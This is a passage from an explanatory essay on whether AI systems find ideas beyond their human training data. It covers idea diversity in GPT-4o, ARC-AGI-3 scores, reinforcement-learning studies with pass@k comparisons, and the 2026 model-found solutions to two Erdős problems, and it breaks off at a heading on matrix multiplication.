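Unlike the tests so far, some questions have many good answers, so researchers can also measure how much of the range a model covers. Deng and colleagues collected ten ideas for fitness products from each of 99 people and each of 99 separate GPT-4o sessions. They classified each idea by the kind of fitness it served, the need it met and the form it took. The people's ideas covered 208 different combinations, while the model's covered only 89.

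Most of the difference appeared in the first idea. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of ten people or ten sessions and counted the categories that their first ideas covered. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories, one of each type, and ten completely different ones could cover nearly all 28. Groups of people averaged 14.3 categories, and groups of GPT-4o sessions averaged 8.7. The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.2, so its sessions started with almost the same idea.

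After that first idea, however, people and GPT-4o added new categories at nearly the same rate, about one per idea, so a single GPT-4o session was about as fixated as a single person. People were more varied as a group because, unlike the model's sessions, they started with different ideas.

Deng and colleagues attribute this partly to the way a model merges everyone's knowledge into one distribution. An invented example shows that merging can't be the whole explanation. Suppose 100 people each give their own unique idea half the time and one shared idea the other half. Asking each person once produces about 51 different ideas. A model that reproduced the merged distribution exactly would give the shared idea half the time and each unique idea 0.5% of the time. Asking it 100 times would still produce about 40 different ideas.

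Most of the variety disappears if the likely answers become even likelier. If we square the model's probabilities and rescale them to add up to one, the common idea's share rises from 50% to 99%. In 100 attempts, the model would then give only about one answer other than the common idea. Training that rewards the answers people prefer could have a similar effect. Deng and colleagues suspect that such training made the newer model narrower, but they didn't test this by comparing a model before and after it.

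Most models have a setting called temperature that can flatten the probabilities again, but raising it didn't close the gap in this study. Temperature acts on each small piece of text in turn, so it may change the wording of an idea more readily than the idea itself.

Other studies compare models from different companies. Most of them use an embedding, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two answers **x** and **y** is usually

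*d* = 1 − cos(**x**, **y**)

which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, used real requests that people had made to chatbots and found that models repeated themselves and also resembled one another.

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) used 100 of the same requests to test whether models are becoming more alike. They tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, and compared only models from different providers that came out at around the same time. The average distance between models fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the real requests, but from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when the models were asked for unusual uses for ten everyday objects. The distance declined in all 1,000 random selections of which model represented each provider.

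However, embedding similarity can reflect wording more than ideas. Deng and colleagues found that two people's nearly identical suggestions about eating fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors and an app. They estimate that the gap between people and GPT-4o is two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as when measured with their categories. Patel and colleagues also treated each list of uses as a single text, so some of the decline could come from style if companies have trained their models to write lists in the same way.

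### What a different prompt can change

A model's tendency to propose a narrow range of ideas matters less if prompts can easily shift it. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompts on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with design problems such as an irrigation system or a better way to buy train tickets. Some prompts followed elaborate methods that designers use to generate ideas. Others simply told the model to go beyond the obvious or to avoid categories it had already used. All the methods made the ideas more novel on average, and the simple instructions generally worked as well as the elaborate ones or better.

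But the models' answers still resembled one another and leaned strongly towards digital technology. Prompting every model to be wild may just produce the same wild ideas from all of them.

Deng and colleagues had more success by giving each session a different starting point. They told the model to answer as one of 99 randomly chosen characters, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. This raised the number of combinations from 89 to 208, the same as for people. Using famous fitness entrepreneurs as the characters worked less well, producing 164 combinations, perhaps because a model associates them with similar things. The drawback of the ordinary characters was that each session stuck more closely to its character's interests.

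To counter this, the researchers had the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different, and only then develop the ideas. With both changes, 83 sessions covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for 83 people. When people followed a similar procedure, they covered 184, so the revision step helped the model but not them. This is good evidence that GPT-4o had many more ideas available than it normally proposed. The study measured only how widely the ideas were spread, not how good they were.

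### Imitation and innovation

Some psychologists think that even a very varied model would only pass on what people already know. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik compare language models to writing, printing and libraries, which spread discoveries without making any. They contrast these with children, who find out how things work by trying them.

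Researchers tested whether children, adults and AI models could pick an unusual tool for a task. Suppose you need to draw a circle and have no compass, only a ruler, a teapot and a stove. The ruler is the object most closely associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round base that you can trace. Children and adults usually chose the object that would work. The models of the time were good at judging which objects belong together but worse than people at finding the unusual tool.

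One reply is that people's writing records methods as well as answers. A model that has read many accounts of people testing guesses and correcting mistakes might learn to do the same with a problem nobody has written about. The tool experiment doesn't rule this out, because the models had to make a choice and couldn't try anything out. A better test would put a model in an unfamiliar situation and let it experiment.

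ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, does roughly this. The games come with no instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all of them. As the masked platform game showed, people bring very general assumptions to such games, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating. A system without this kind of common sense should struggle, even if it had read a great deal.

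At first, the models did. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among leading models at the March 2026 launch, 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. The other harness used features that OpenAI, Astra's developer, designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. The 99.9% therefore reflects both the model and OpenAI's tools, so we can't compare it with the earlier scores. The difference suggests that many of Astra's failures on the Standard harness came from losing track of what it had already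 learned, and fewer from being unable to work out the rules.

These results are evidence that language models can explore unfamiliar situations. They are weaker evidence about what models can learn from imitation alone, because developers now also train them by rewarding success.

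## Does reinforcement learning take a language model beyond its human training data?

When developers reward a model for success, it no longer has to predict what a person would write. If it tries a method that people don't use and the method works, training makes the model more likely to use it again. AlphaGo Zero found new moves in Go this way. Researchers disagree about whether language models also learn new methods, or only become more reliable at methods they already learned from human text.

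### Rewarding answers that pass

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems with an automatic checker. In mathematics, the checker can compare the model's final answer with the known one. In programming, it can run the model's code on a set of tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the checker scores them. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, and the adjusted model moves on to the next problems.

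Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek did it. Their model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer received a number called its advantage:

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score of answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so each right answer has more influence when right answers are rare.

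If all 16 answers are wrong, none scores above the average, so training has nothing to reinforce. A method that the model uses once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 answers. DeepSeek's training went through the questions about 1.6 times, so the model wrote about 26 answers to a typical question. A method that rare probably never appeared in the answers to that question.

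Training can still reach such a method indirectly. The same weights produce the answers to every problem, so if the model earns rewards for checking its results on easy problems, it may start checking them on hard ones too. An answer that was too rare to appear before may then appear often enough to earn a reward.

Reinforcement learning can also make some correct answers less likely. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so raising some means lowering others. *AGPO* (2026) points out that the lowered ones may include correct answers the model hasn't tried yet.

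The random noise in AlphaGo Zero's search protected it against this. Such noise is harder to use with a language model, because random words usually ruin a proof, whereas a random legal move in Go still leaves a playable game. Guo and colleagues tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo, but found that text has too many possible continuations and that a good value network was too hard to train.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

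Developers usually train a model on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped this step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero because they hypothesized that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". They argue that solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that went into them. Their only instruction to the model was to write its reasoning before its answer.

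On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor. Its reasoning also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, and the model increasingly rechecked its work or tried another approach. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and surged after about 8,000 steps. The researchers treat this as a sign that the model developed its own way of reasoning, but they had also doubled the maximum length of its answers at step 8,200, which gave it more room to recheck its work.

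R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. For its main release, DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore added thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and a reward for staying in one language. R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on the AIME (79.8%), but worse on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). These results give the hypothesis some support, but the models differed in too many other ways to conclude that human-style reasoning caused the lower scores.

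R1-Zero had also learned from a great deal of human reasoning before reinforcement learning began. Guo and colleagues say its base model was trained on many worked solutions in mathematics and programming, which let it produce plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether those answers mattered, the researchers applied the same reinforcement learning to a smaller mathematical model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It scored 22.3% on the AIME, versus 7.9% for a version with ordinary training. The gains therefore don't depend on copying an earlier reasoning model, though the experiment doesn't rule out that they depend on copying people.

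Despite its name, R1-Zero is less like AlphaGo Zero than like AlphaGo Master, which learned from human games and then improved through self-play. Nobody could train a language model on these problems from random weights, because random text would almost never pass the checker.

### More tries for the base model

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the trained models could solve anything that their base models couldn't. They compared the two by pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If a model writes *n* answers to a problem and *c* of them are right, the estimate is

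pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked from the *n* are all wrong.

The number of tries can change which model scores higher. Suppose, in an invented example, that a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on each try. After training, the model always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one try per problem, the trained model leads by 80% to 1%. With 100 tries, the base model solves about 63% of the problems at least once. It overtakes the trained model at about 160 tries and reaches 92% at 256.

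Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, using open models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). The table shows the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on competition mathematics problems it did not train on.

| Training steps | Solved on the first try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
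| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model didn't, but missed four that the base model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it already had, and that its abilities remain "bounded by the base model".

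They argue that the base model's prior both helps and limits training. Without it, the model would never write anything that earned a reward. But answers that stray far from it are usually nonsense and earn nothing, so training pushes the model back towards what it already knew.

By contrast, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many tries both were given. This is some evidence against the idea that imitation is what limits a model to familiar solutions. Similarly, AlphaGo's network trained on human games suggested more varied moves than its network trained by self-play.

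### Is pass@*k* a good measure of ability?

Pass@*k* counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is correct. Most people would hesitate to say that a student can solve a problem if she gets it right once in 256 attempts and can't tell which attempt was right. The measure is useful when a proof checker or a test suite can pick out the right answer, but someone who asks a chatbot a question and can't check the reply depends on the first try.

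A model can also be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would correctly answer about 23% of the problems within 256 tries and nearly all of them within 8,000. Real models don't guess evenly, but a model whose answers vary widely will still get more lucky hits than one that repeats the same few answers. Since reinforcement learning makes final answers less varied, some of the problems a model seems to lose the ability to solve after training may be ones the base model only guessed correctly.

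To check whether the correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 they checked, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six, leaving out one unclear case. Luck is also a poor explanation for the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by accident. The crossing is therefore probably real, though very large numbers of tries on the AIME may exaggerate it.

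### Training for longer

The training runs in these comparisons may have been too short, or may have used problems too familiar to the base models. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning can add a good deal in areas where the base model is weak. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and took several measures to keep it from settling too early on a few kinds of answer.

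Several of the same researchers then helped test this claim. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their starting models, question by question, on mathematics, science, logic, programming and factual questions. They gave each model thousands of tries at most questions and counted a question as solved if any try succeeded.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Solved only after training | Solved only before training | Solved by neither |
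|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance. A model with a one in 5,000 chance of solving a question on each try may succeed in one set of 5,000 tries and fail in the next without having changed. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and 48 gains against 175 losses is far too uneven for that.

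In hard graph-colouring puzzles, where neighbouring points must have different colours, an earlier ProRL model solved 96% on the first try and its starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them when given 2,048 tries. In puzzles that involve counting animals' legs, the trained model led by 28% to 4% on the first try, but the starting model led by 40% to 30% after 1,024 tries. On three other tasks, including a different graph-colouring one, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of tries. ProRL's developers were therefore right that training can extend what a model solves, but it did so on only a few tasks, and the losses on others were larger.

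The starting model in the ProRL comparison had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it was not strictly a base model. It may already have acquired many of the gains from DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning through that imitation.

The losses may also hide some real learning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all of 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, but the overall score didn't show it because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Luck could account for part of this gain, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each try fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. But when the researchers limited the training updates to the hardest problems, the model's pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's, which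 luck can't easily explain. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve, which developers could avoid.

### Combining old skills

A long solution may be new even if every step in it is familiar. As in the StarCraft example, gains at each step multiply. A model that gets each of ten independent steps right 20% of the time will complete the solution about once in ten million tries. If practice on easier problems raises that 20% to 90%, the model will complete it about 35% of the time. The model has only become more reliable at each step, but it can now solve a problem that it would almost never have solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in roughly this way.

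In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tested whether models combine skills. They used the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and drew each solution as a tree showing which calculations used the results of others. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than it had been given in training and produce solutions with tree shapes that had not appeared there. It remained weak on some of the more lopsided shapes.

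In other experiments, models were much worse at combining skills when they had only practised them separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), a test of whether models can reason "outside the box" in mathematics, reinforcement learning greatly improved individual skills, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed when a problem needed both. In most cases, accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a different strategy from those in training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, though training on the combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

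When the practice problems do require combinations, models can often go beyond what they practiced. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the model needed the answer to one to solve the other. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 78%, compared with 58%. These are average scores rather than pass@*k*, so they don't show whether the models given ordinary reinforcement learning would have solved the same chains with enough tries.

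Researchers still disagree about whether a model can learn to combine skills without seeing examples of how to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes an experiment with chains of algebra problems. Models that had first seen worked examples of two-part chains learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five parts, but models that had seen only the separate parts did not improve. The paper notes that this conflicts with work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had.

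One possible explanation is that the two groups' models started with different chances of success. However well a model handles the parts of a chain, it must sometimes complete the whole chain, even by accident, to earn a reward it can learn from.

### What would count as a new ability?

Strictly speaking, reinforcement learning never adds an answer to a language model's search space because, as Wu and colleagues explain, the model gives every possible text some probability above zero both before and after training. Training changes how likely the model is to propose each text, so sharpening an old ability differs from adding a new one only in how unlikely the answer was beforehand. An answer whose probability rises from 12% to 96% was already inside the model's box, while one that rises from one in ten million to 35% was outside it for any practical number of tries.

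To show that an ability is new, researchers would therefore have to show that the earlier model had very little chance of solving the problem. Failing 256 times in a row is weak evidence, because the model could still have about a 1% chance of succeeding on each try. After 8,000 failures, that chance could be at most about 0.04%. With artificial problems made of known steps, researchers can instead estimate the chance from how often the model gets each step right. They would also have to give the earlier model a second set of tries as a control, check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and use problems whose solutions the model could not have seen.

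Researchers have also looked for new abilities inside the models, with conflicting results. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on grade-school problems. Its accuracy on the first try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share it solved within 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Mistakes in its reasoning were about equally detectable from its internal activity at every stage, so training had apparently not made the model better at distinguishing mistakes from correct reasoning. But the gain in accuracy was also small, and the model had little left to learn from problems when it could already solve 94.5% of them within 256 tries.

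*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. The paper interprets them as signs of abilities that the training built from scratch, but they could also be patterns the model already had and began to use for a new purpose. Neither explanation would directly show whether the model can solve anything new.

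### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the results may depend on model size. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. These models wrote longer answers but tended to repeat themselves, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. A better base model produces more correct answers to reinforce and may apply what it learns more widely, so it could gain new abilities where a small one only becomes more reliable.

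In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the 14-billion-parameter models lost fewer problems than the 1.5-billion-parameter model. But the models also had different starting models and training methods, and all of them lost more problems than they gained.

Yue and colleagues studied models that write one answer and receive one score. They suggest that a model might get beyond its base model if it can act, see the result and try again, and companies now train their leading models on long tasks of this sort. A programming agent that runs its code and reads the error message gets information that wasn't in its training text or its earlier guesses, so the limits of a single-answer model may not apply to it.

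Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the leading models because companies generally don't release the base versions. The best public evidence so far suggests that short training on problems with one answer and one score mostly makes small models more reliable at what they can already do, and sometimes extends what they can do. Outsiders have to use the largest models' output to judge whether this is also true of them.

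## Have machines found solutions that experts had overlooked?

Problems that experts have worked on for decades are a good place to look for overlooked solutions, because published papers record what people tried. In spring 2026, language models solved two such problems from the many open questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Mathematicians have since explained how the solutions work and why nobody had found them.

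### Sets in which no number divides another

A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if no number in it divides another. The primes are a primitive set, and so are 6, 10 and 15. The numbers 3, 5 and 12 are not, because 3 divides 12. Erdős measured the size of a primitive set *A* by

*f*(*A*) = Σ 1 / (*a* log *a*)

where the sum includes every number *a* in the set and log is the natural logarithm. The set of 6, 10 and 15 scores about 0.16. All the primes together score about 1.64, the highest score possible for numbers above 1.

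A set that contains only large numbers can't score as high. In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in the set is at least *x*, the score is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. Before 2026, Jared Lichtman of Stanford University had proven the best limit, about 1.399.

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. He told Scientific American, in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, that he didn't know what the problem was. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, the model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up.

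The proof works with chains of numbers in which each divides the next, such as 1, 2, 4, 12. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain. Suppose a random procedure generates chains and has probability *w*(*n*) of visiting the number *n*. No chain visits two members of *A*, so the probabilities of visiting its members can't add up to more than 1:

Σ *w*(*a*) ≤ 1

The conjecture follows if some procedure visits every large *n* with probability close to 1/(*n* log *n*).

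Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, explains in his blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (What's new, 2026) that much of the earlier work had in effect used one such procedure without describing it that way. Going down from a number, the procedure divides by the largest prime factor at each step, so 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. The upward version starts at 1 and multiplies by random primes. It visits *n* with probability about 0.56/(*n* log *P*), where *P* is the largest prime factor of *n*. Numbers with only small prime factors therefore get more visits than the proof needs, so the basic argument proves only a limit of 1.78.

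The model's proof amounts to using a different procedure, which goes from *n* to *n*/*q* with probability Λ(*q*)/log *n*. Here Λ, the von Mangoldt function, equals log *p* if *q* is a power of a prime *p*, and zero otherwise. The probabilities add up to one because of a well-known identity:

Σ Λ(*q*) = log *n*, summed over all *q* that divide *n*

From 12, the procedure goes to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each, and to 4 with probability 44%. Its upward version visits each large *n* with almost exactly the required probability, so the waste disappears and the limit drops to 1.

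### A wrong turn at the first move

In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), including Price, Lichtman and Tao, write that researchers seem to have overlooked this method since a 1935 paper by Erdős. None of its ingredients was obscure. The von Mangoldt identity is standard in number theory, and the paper describes its arguments as generalisations of David Lubell's short 1966 proof about families of sets, published the same year as the conjecture.

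Tao told Scientific American that people had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and compared it to a mental block. In heise online's *Creative solution*, he identifies that move as translating the problem into a continuous setting, which is how earlier researchers usually began. The AI runs consistently stayed with whole numbers and used tools from discrete mathematics. The usual approach had produced steadily better limits. Like the smothered mate in the chess experiment, it worked well enough that nobody had a strong reason to start again.

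Several runs began the same way, which matters as much as the proof. If only one run in thousands had stayed with whole numbers, the solution might have been luck. The consistency suggests that the model was likely to start in a way that specialists had hardly considered. It was trained on work from the specialists' field, but also from neighbouring fields where the identity and the chain method are familiar.

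Experts still had to do a lot of work on the result. Lichtman called the model's raw proof "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Tao shortened it, and Alexeev and colleagues wrote and reviewed the final proofs themselves. The company Math Inc. translated a version into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The method then proved useful on other problems. In another unaided run, GPT-5.4 Pro proved a second conjecture from 1966, and people and models together used the method to settle a revised version of a conjecture that specialists regarded as central to the area. On his blog, What's new, Tao separates generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, which means fitting it into the rest of mathematics. In this case generating and verifying the proof were very quick, but digesting it remained slow and needed experts.

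### How many pairs can be one unit apart?

The second problem is easier to picture. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a flat sheet. A straight row gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2*n*.

Erdős improved on this by shrinking the grid until a longer distance became the unit. On a grid of whole-number points, a distance of 5 occurs often because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Each point away from the edge has 12 others at that distance, so dividing every length by 5 gives about 6*n* pairs one unit apart. Larger grids can use numbers that can be written as the sum of two squares in many more ways.

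The resulting number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*, but when it is written as a power of *n*, the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1 shrinks towards zero as *n* increases. Erdős conjectured that any such excess shrinks to zero for every arrangement. In the table, *c* and *C* are fixed positive numbers and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* increases.

| Result | Largest possible number of unit pairs |
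|---|---|
| Erdős's grid (1946) | at least *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) |
| Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter (1984) | at most *C* × *n*^(4/3) |
| Erdős's conjecture | at most *n*^(1 + o(1)) |
| OpenAI's model (May 2026) | at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) for some fixed *δ* above zero |
| Version simplified by mathematicians (May 2026) | the same, with *δ* about 6 × 10^−38 |
| Sawin (May 2026) | at least *n*^1.014, up to a constant factor |

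The 2026 lower bounds hold for infinitely many values of *n*, which is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI announced the result on 20 May. According to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*, researchers gave an internal model the conjecture and let it work on its own.

### The construction

Erdős's grid points can be written as *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. They serve as the whole numbers of one *number field*, a number system made by adding the roots of an equation to the ordinary fractions. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains how the model replaced this field with an infinite sequence of larger ones.

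The whole numbers of a larger field form a grid in a space with many dimensions. Each grid point has *f* coordinates, and each coordinate is a position on a flat sheet. The construction takes all the grid points in a bounded region and keeps only the first coordinate of each, which gives an ordinary set of points on a sheet. If a step between two grid points has length 1 in every coordinate, the two points are one unit apart on the sheet. The step is also short in the other coordinates, so when there are few dimensions, both ends usually lie within the region. In many dimensions more steps leave the region, but the loss is small enough for the proof. The more such steps a field has, the more pairs of points on the sheet are one unit apart.

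To get many such steps, the simplified proof uses a prime number, such as 101, that factors as far as possible in every field of the sequence. A field with *f* coordinates then supplies *f* pairs of factors, and the number of ways to combine them grows exponentially with *f*. Only some combinations give a usable step. The number lost depends on the field's class number, and the losses could in principle cancel the whole gain. A construction by Golod and Shafarevich provides an infinite sequence of fields whose class numbers stay small enough to prevent this.

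This gives a fixed gain in the exponent. If a set has at most *A*^*f* points, and each point has on average at least *B*^*f* neighbours one unit away, then a set of *N* points has at least

*N*^(log *B* / log *A*)

neighbours per point. As long as *B* is above 1, the exponent is above zero and doesn't shrink as *f* grows. In Erdős's construction, the field stays the same and more primes come in as the grid grows. The new construction keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the field.

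Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, tightened every step and raised the gain in the exponent from almost nothing to 0.014. That is still modest, since *n*^0.014 doubles only when *n* grows by a factor of about 2 × 10^21. The upper limit from 1984 allows a gain of up to one third.

### Why did people miss it?

The most obvious reason is that most people believed Erdős's conjecture. Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, writes in Alon and colleagues' paper that most of the effort probably went into proving it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had thought about the problem a little but had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture.

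Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by the length of the hints an expert would need. The hint "look for a counterexample" gives more information to someone who expects the conjecture to be true. It gives one bit to a mathematician who thinks a proof and a counterexample are equally likely, but about 4.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 20) to one who gives a counterexample a 5% chance. Gowers guesses that the complete list of hints for this problem would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated solution of a related problem.

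Anyone who did look would also have found the first experiments discouraging. The natural way to extend Erdős's idea is to choose one larger field and let the region grow. Will Sawin shows that this gives Erdős's limit again, whichever field you choose, so these experiments would give no sign that a sequence of fields would help.

Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample in fields of bounded size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found the idea "very scary" because it involves so many choices, such as how large the primes and the region should be, and such attempts often fail. Like the people who learned that they could draw outside the nine dots, he had removed the constraint and still had too many options. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts, if assembled to look for a counterexample, would have found one with about as much effort as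 they spent studying the model's, but she adds that nobody had a reason to assemble them.

The model's working notes show that it divided its effort differently. Arul Shankar reports in the same paper that the model spent a large majority of its reasoning on trying to build a counterexample, and tried ideas from many parts of mathematics before settling on this one. It had presumably read that experts believed the conjecture. It may have considered a counterexample more likely than people did, or it may have had less to lose by trying. A mathematician who puts the chance at 5% can sensibly spend the year on something else. Bloom thinks the model's advantage was its patience combined with its familiarity with a vast amount of technical machinery.

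Two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, verified the proof before outside mathematicians examined it. Daniel Litt, one of the outside mathematicians, says he was soon convinced. Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

Another company's model apparently came close to the same idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that ran many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem without internet access. The system carried failed attempts and partial results forward from each round to the next, and after 15 rounds it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure. The researchers chose this problem after OpenAI had solved it, so the run is not a fair test of how often such a system succeeds. But it suggests that more than one model could find the construction, given enough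 attempts.

### Physics experiments designed by search

Both Erdős solutions came from models trained on a great deal of human mathematics. The physicist Mario Krenn has found unfamiliar designs using programs that were not trained on any text. In *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2016), Krenn, Malik and colleagues ask whether intuition is the best guide to designing experiments in quantum physics, which is often counterintuitive.

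The computer program Melvin combined lasers, crystals, mirrors and other standard parts at random and calculated the quantum state each arrangement would produce. When an arrangement was useful, Melvin simplified it and added it to the parts list, so later searches could use it as a single part. It found a way to entangle three particles of light that each have three possible levels instead of the usual two, which its developers had been unable to design by hand. Many of its designs were asymmetric and hard to follow. People tend to look for arrangements they can understand while designing them, but Melvin's search did not favor such arrangements. The developers later produced the three-particle state in the laboratory, which is a better check than the program's own calculation.

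Krenn, Drori and Adhikari applied a similar idea to gravitational waves in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025). Existing detectors send laser light along two long arms and compare the beams when they return, and physicists have spent decades refining that layout. Their program started from a much more general layout with many possible components and adjusted the components' properties to make the simulated detector more sensitive. The best designs would let a detector observe up to 50 times the volume of space, which means seeing about 3.7 times as far.

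Those results come from simulations, although these include realistic limits on the equipment. A full-scale test would require building a new detector. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is a reason for some caution, because it worked well only under the conditions in which it evolved. Krenn's programs also had priors of a kind, since people chose the parts, the rules for connecting them and the measure of success.

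### Multiplying matrices with fewer steps

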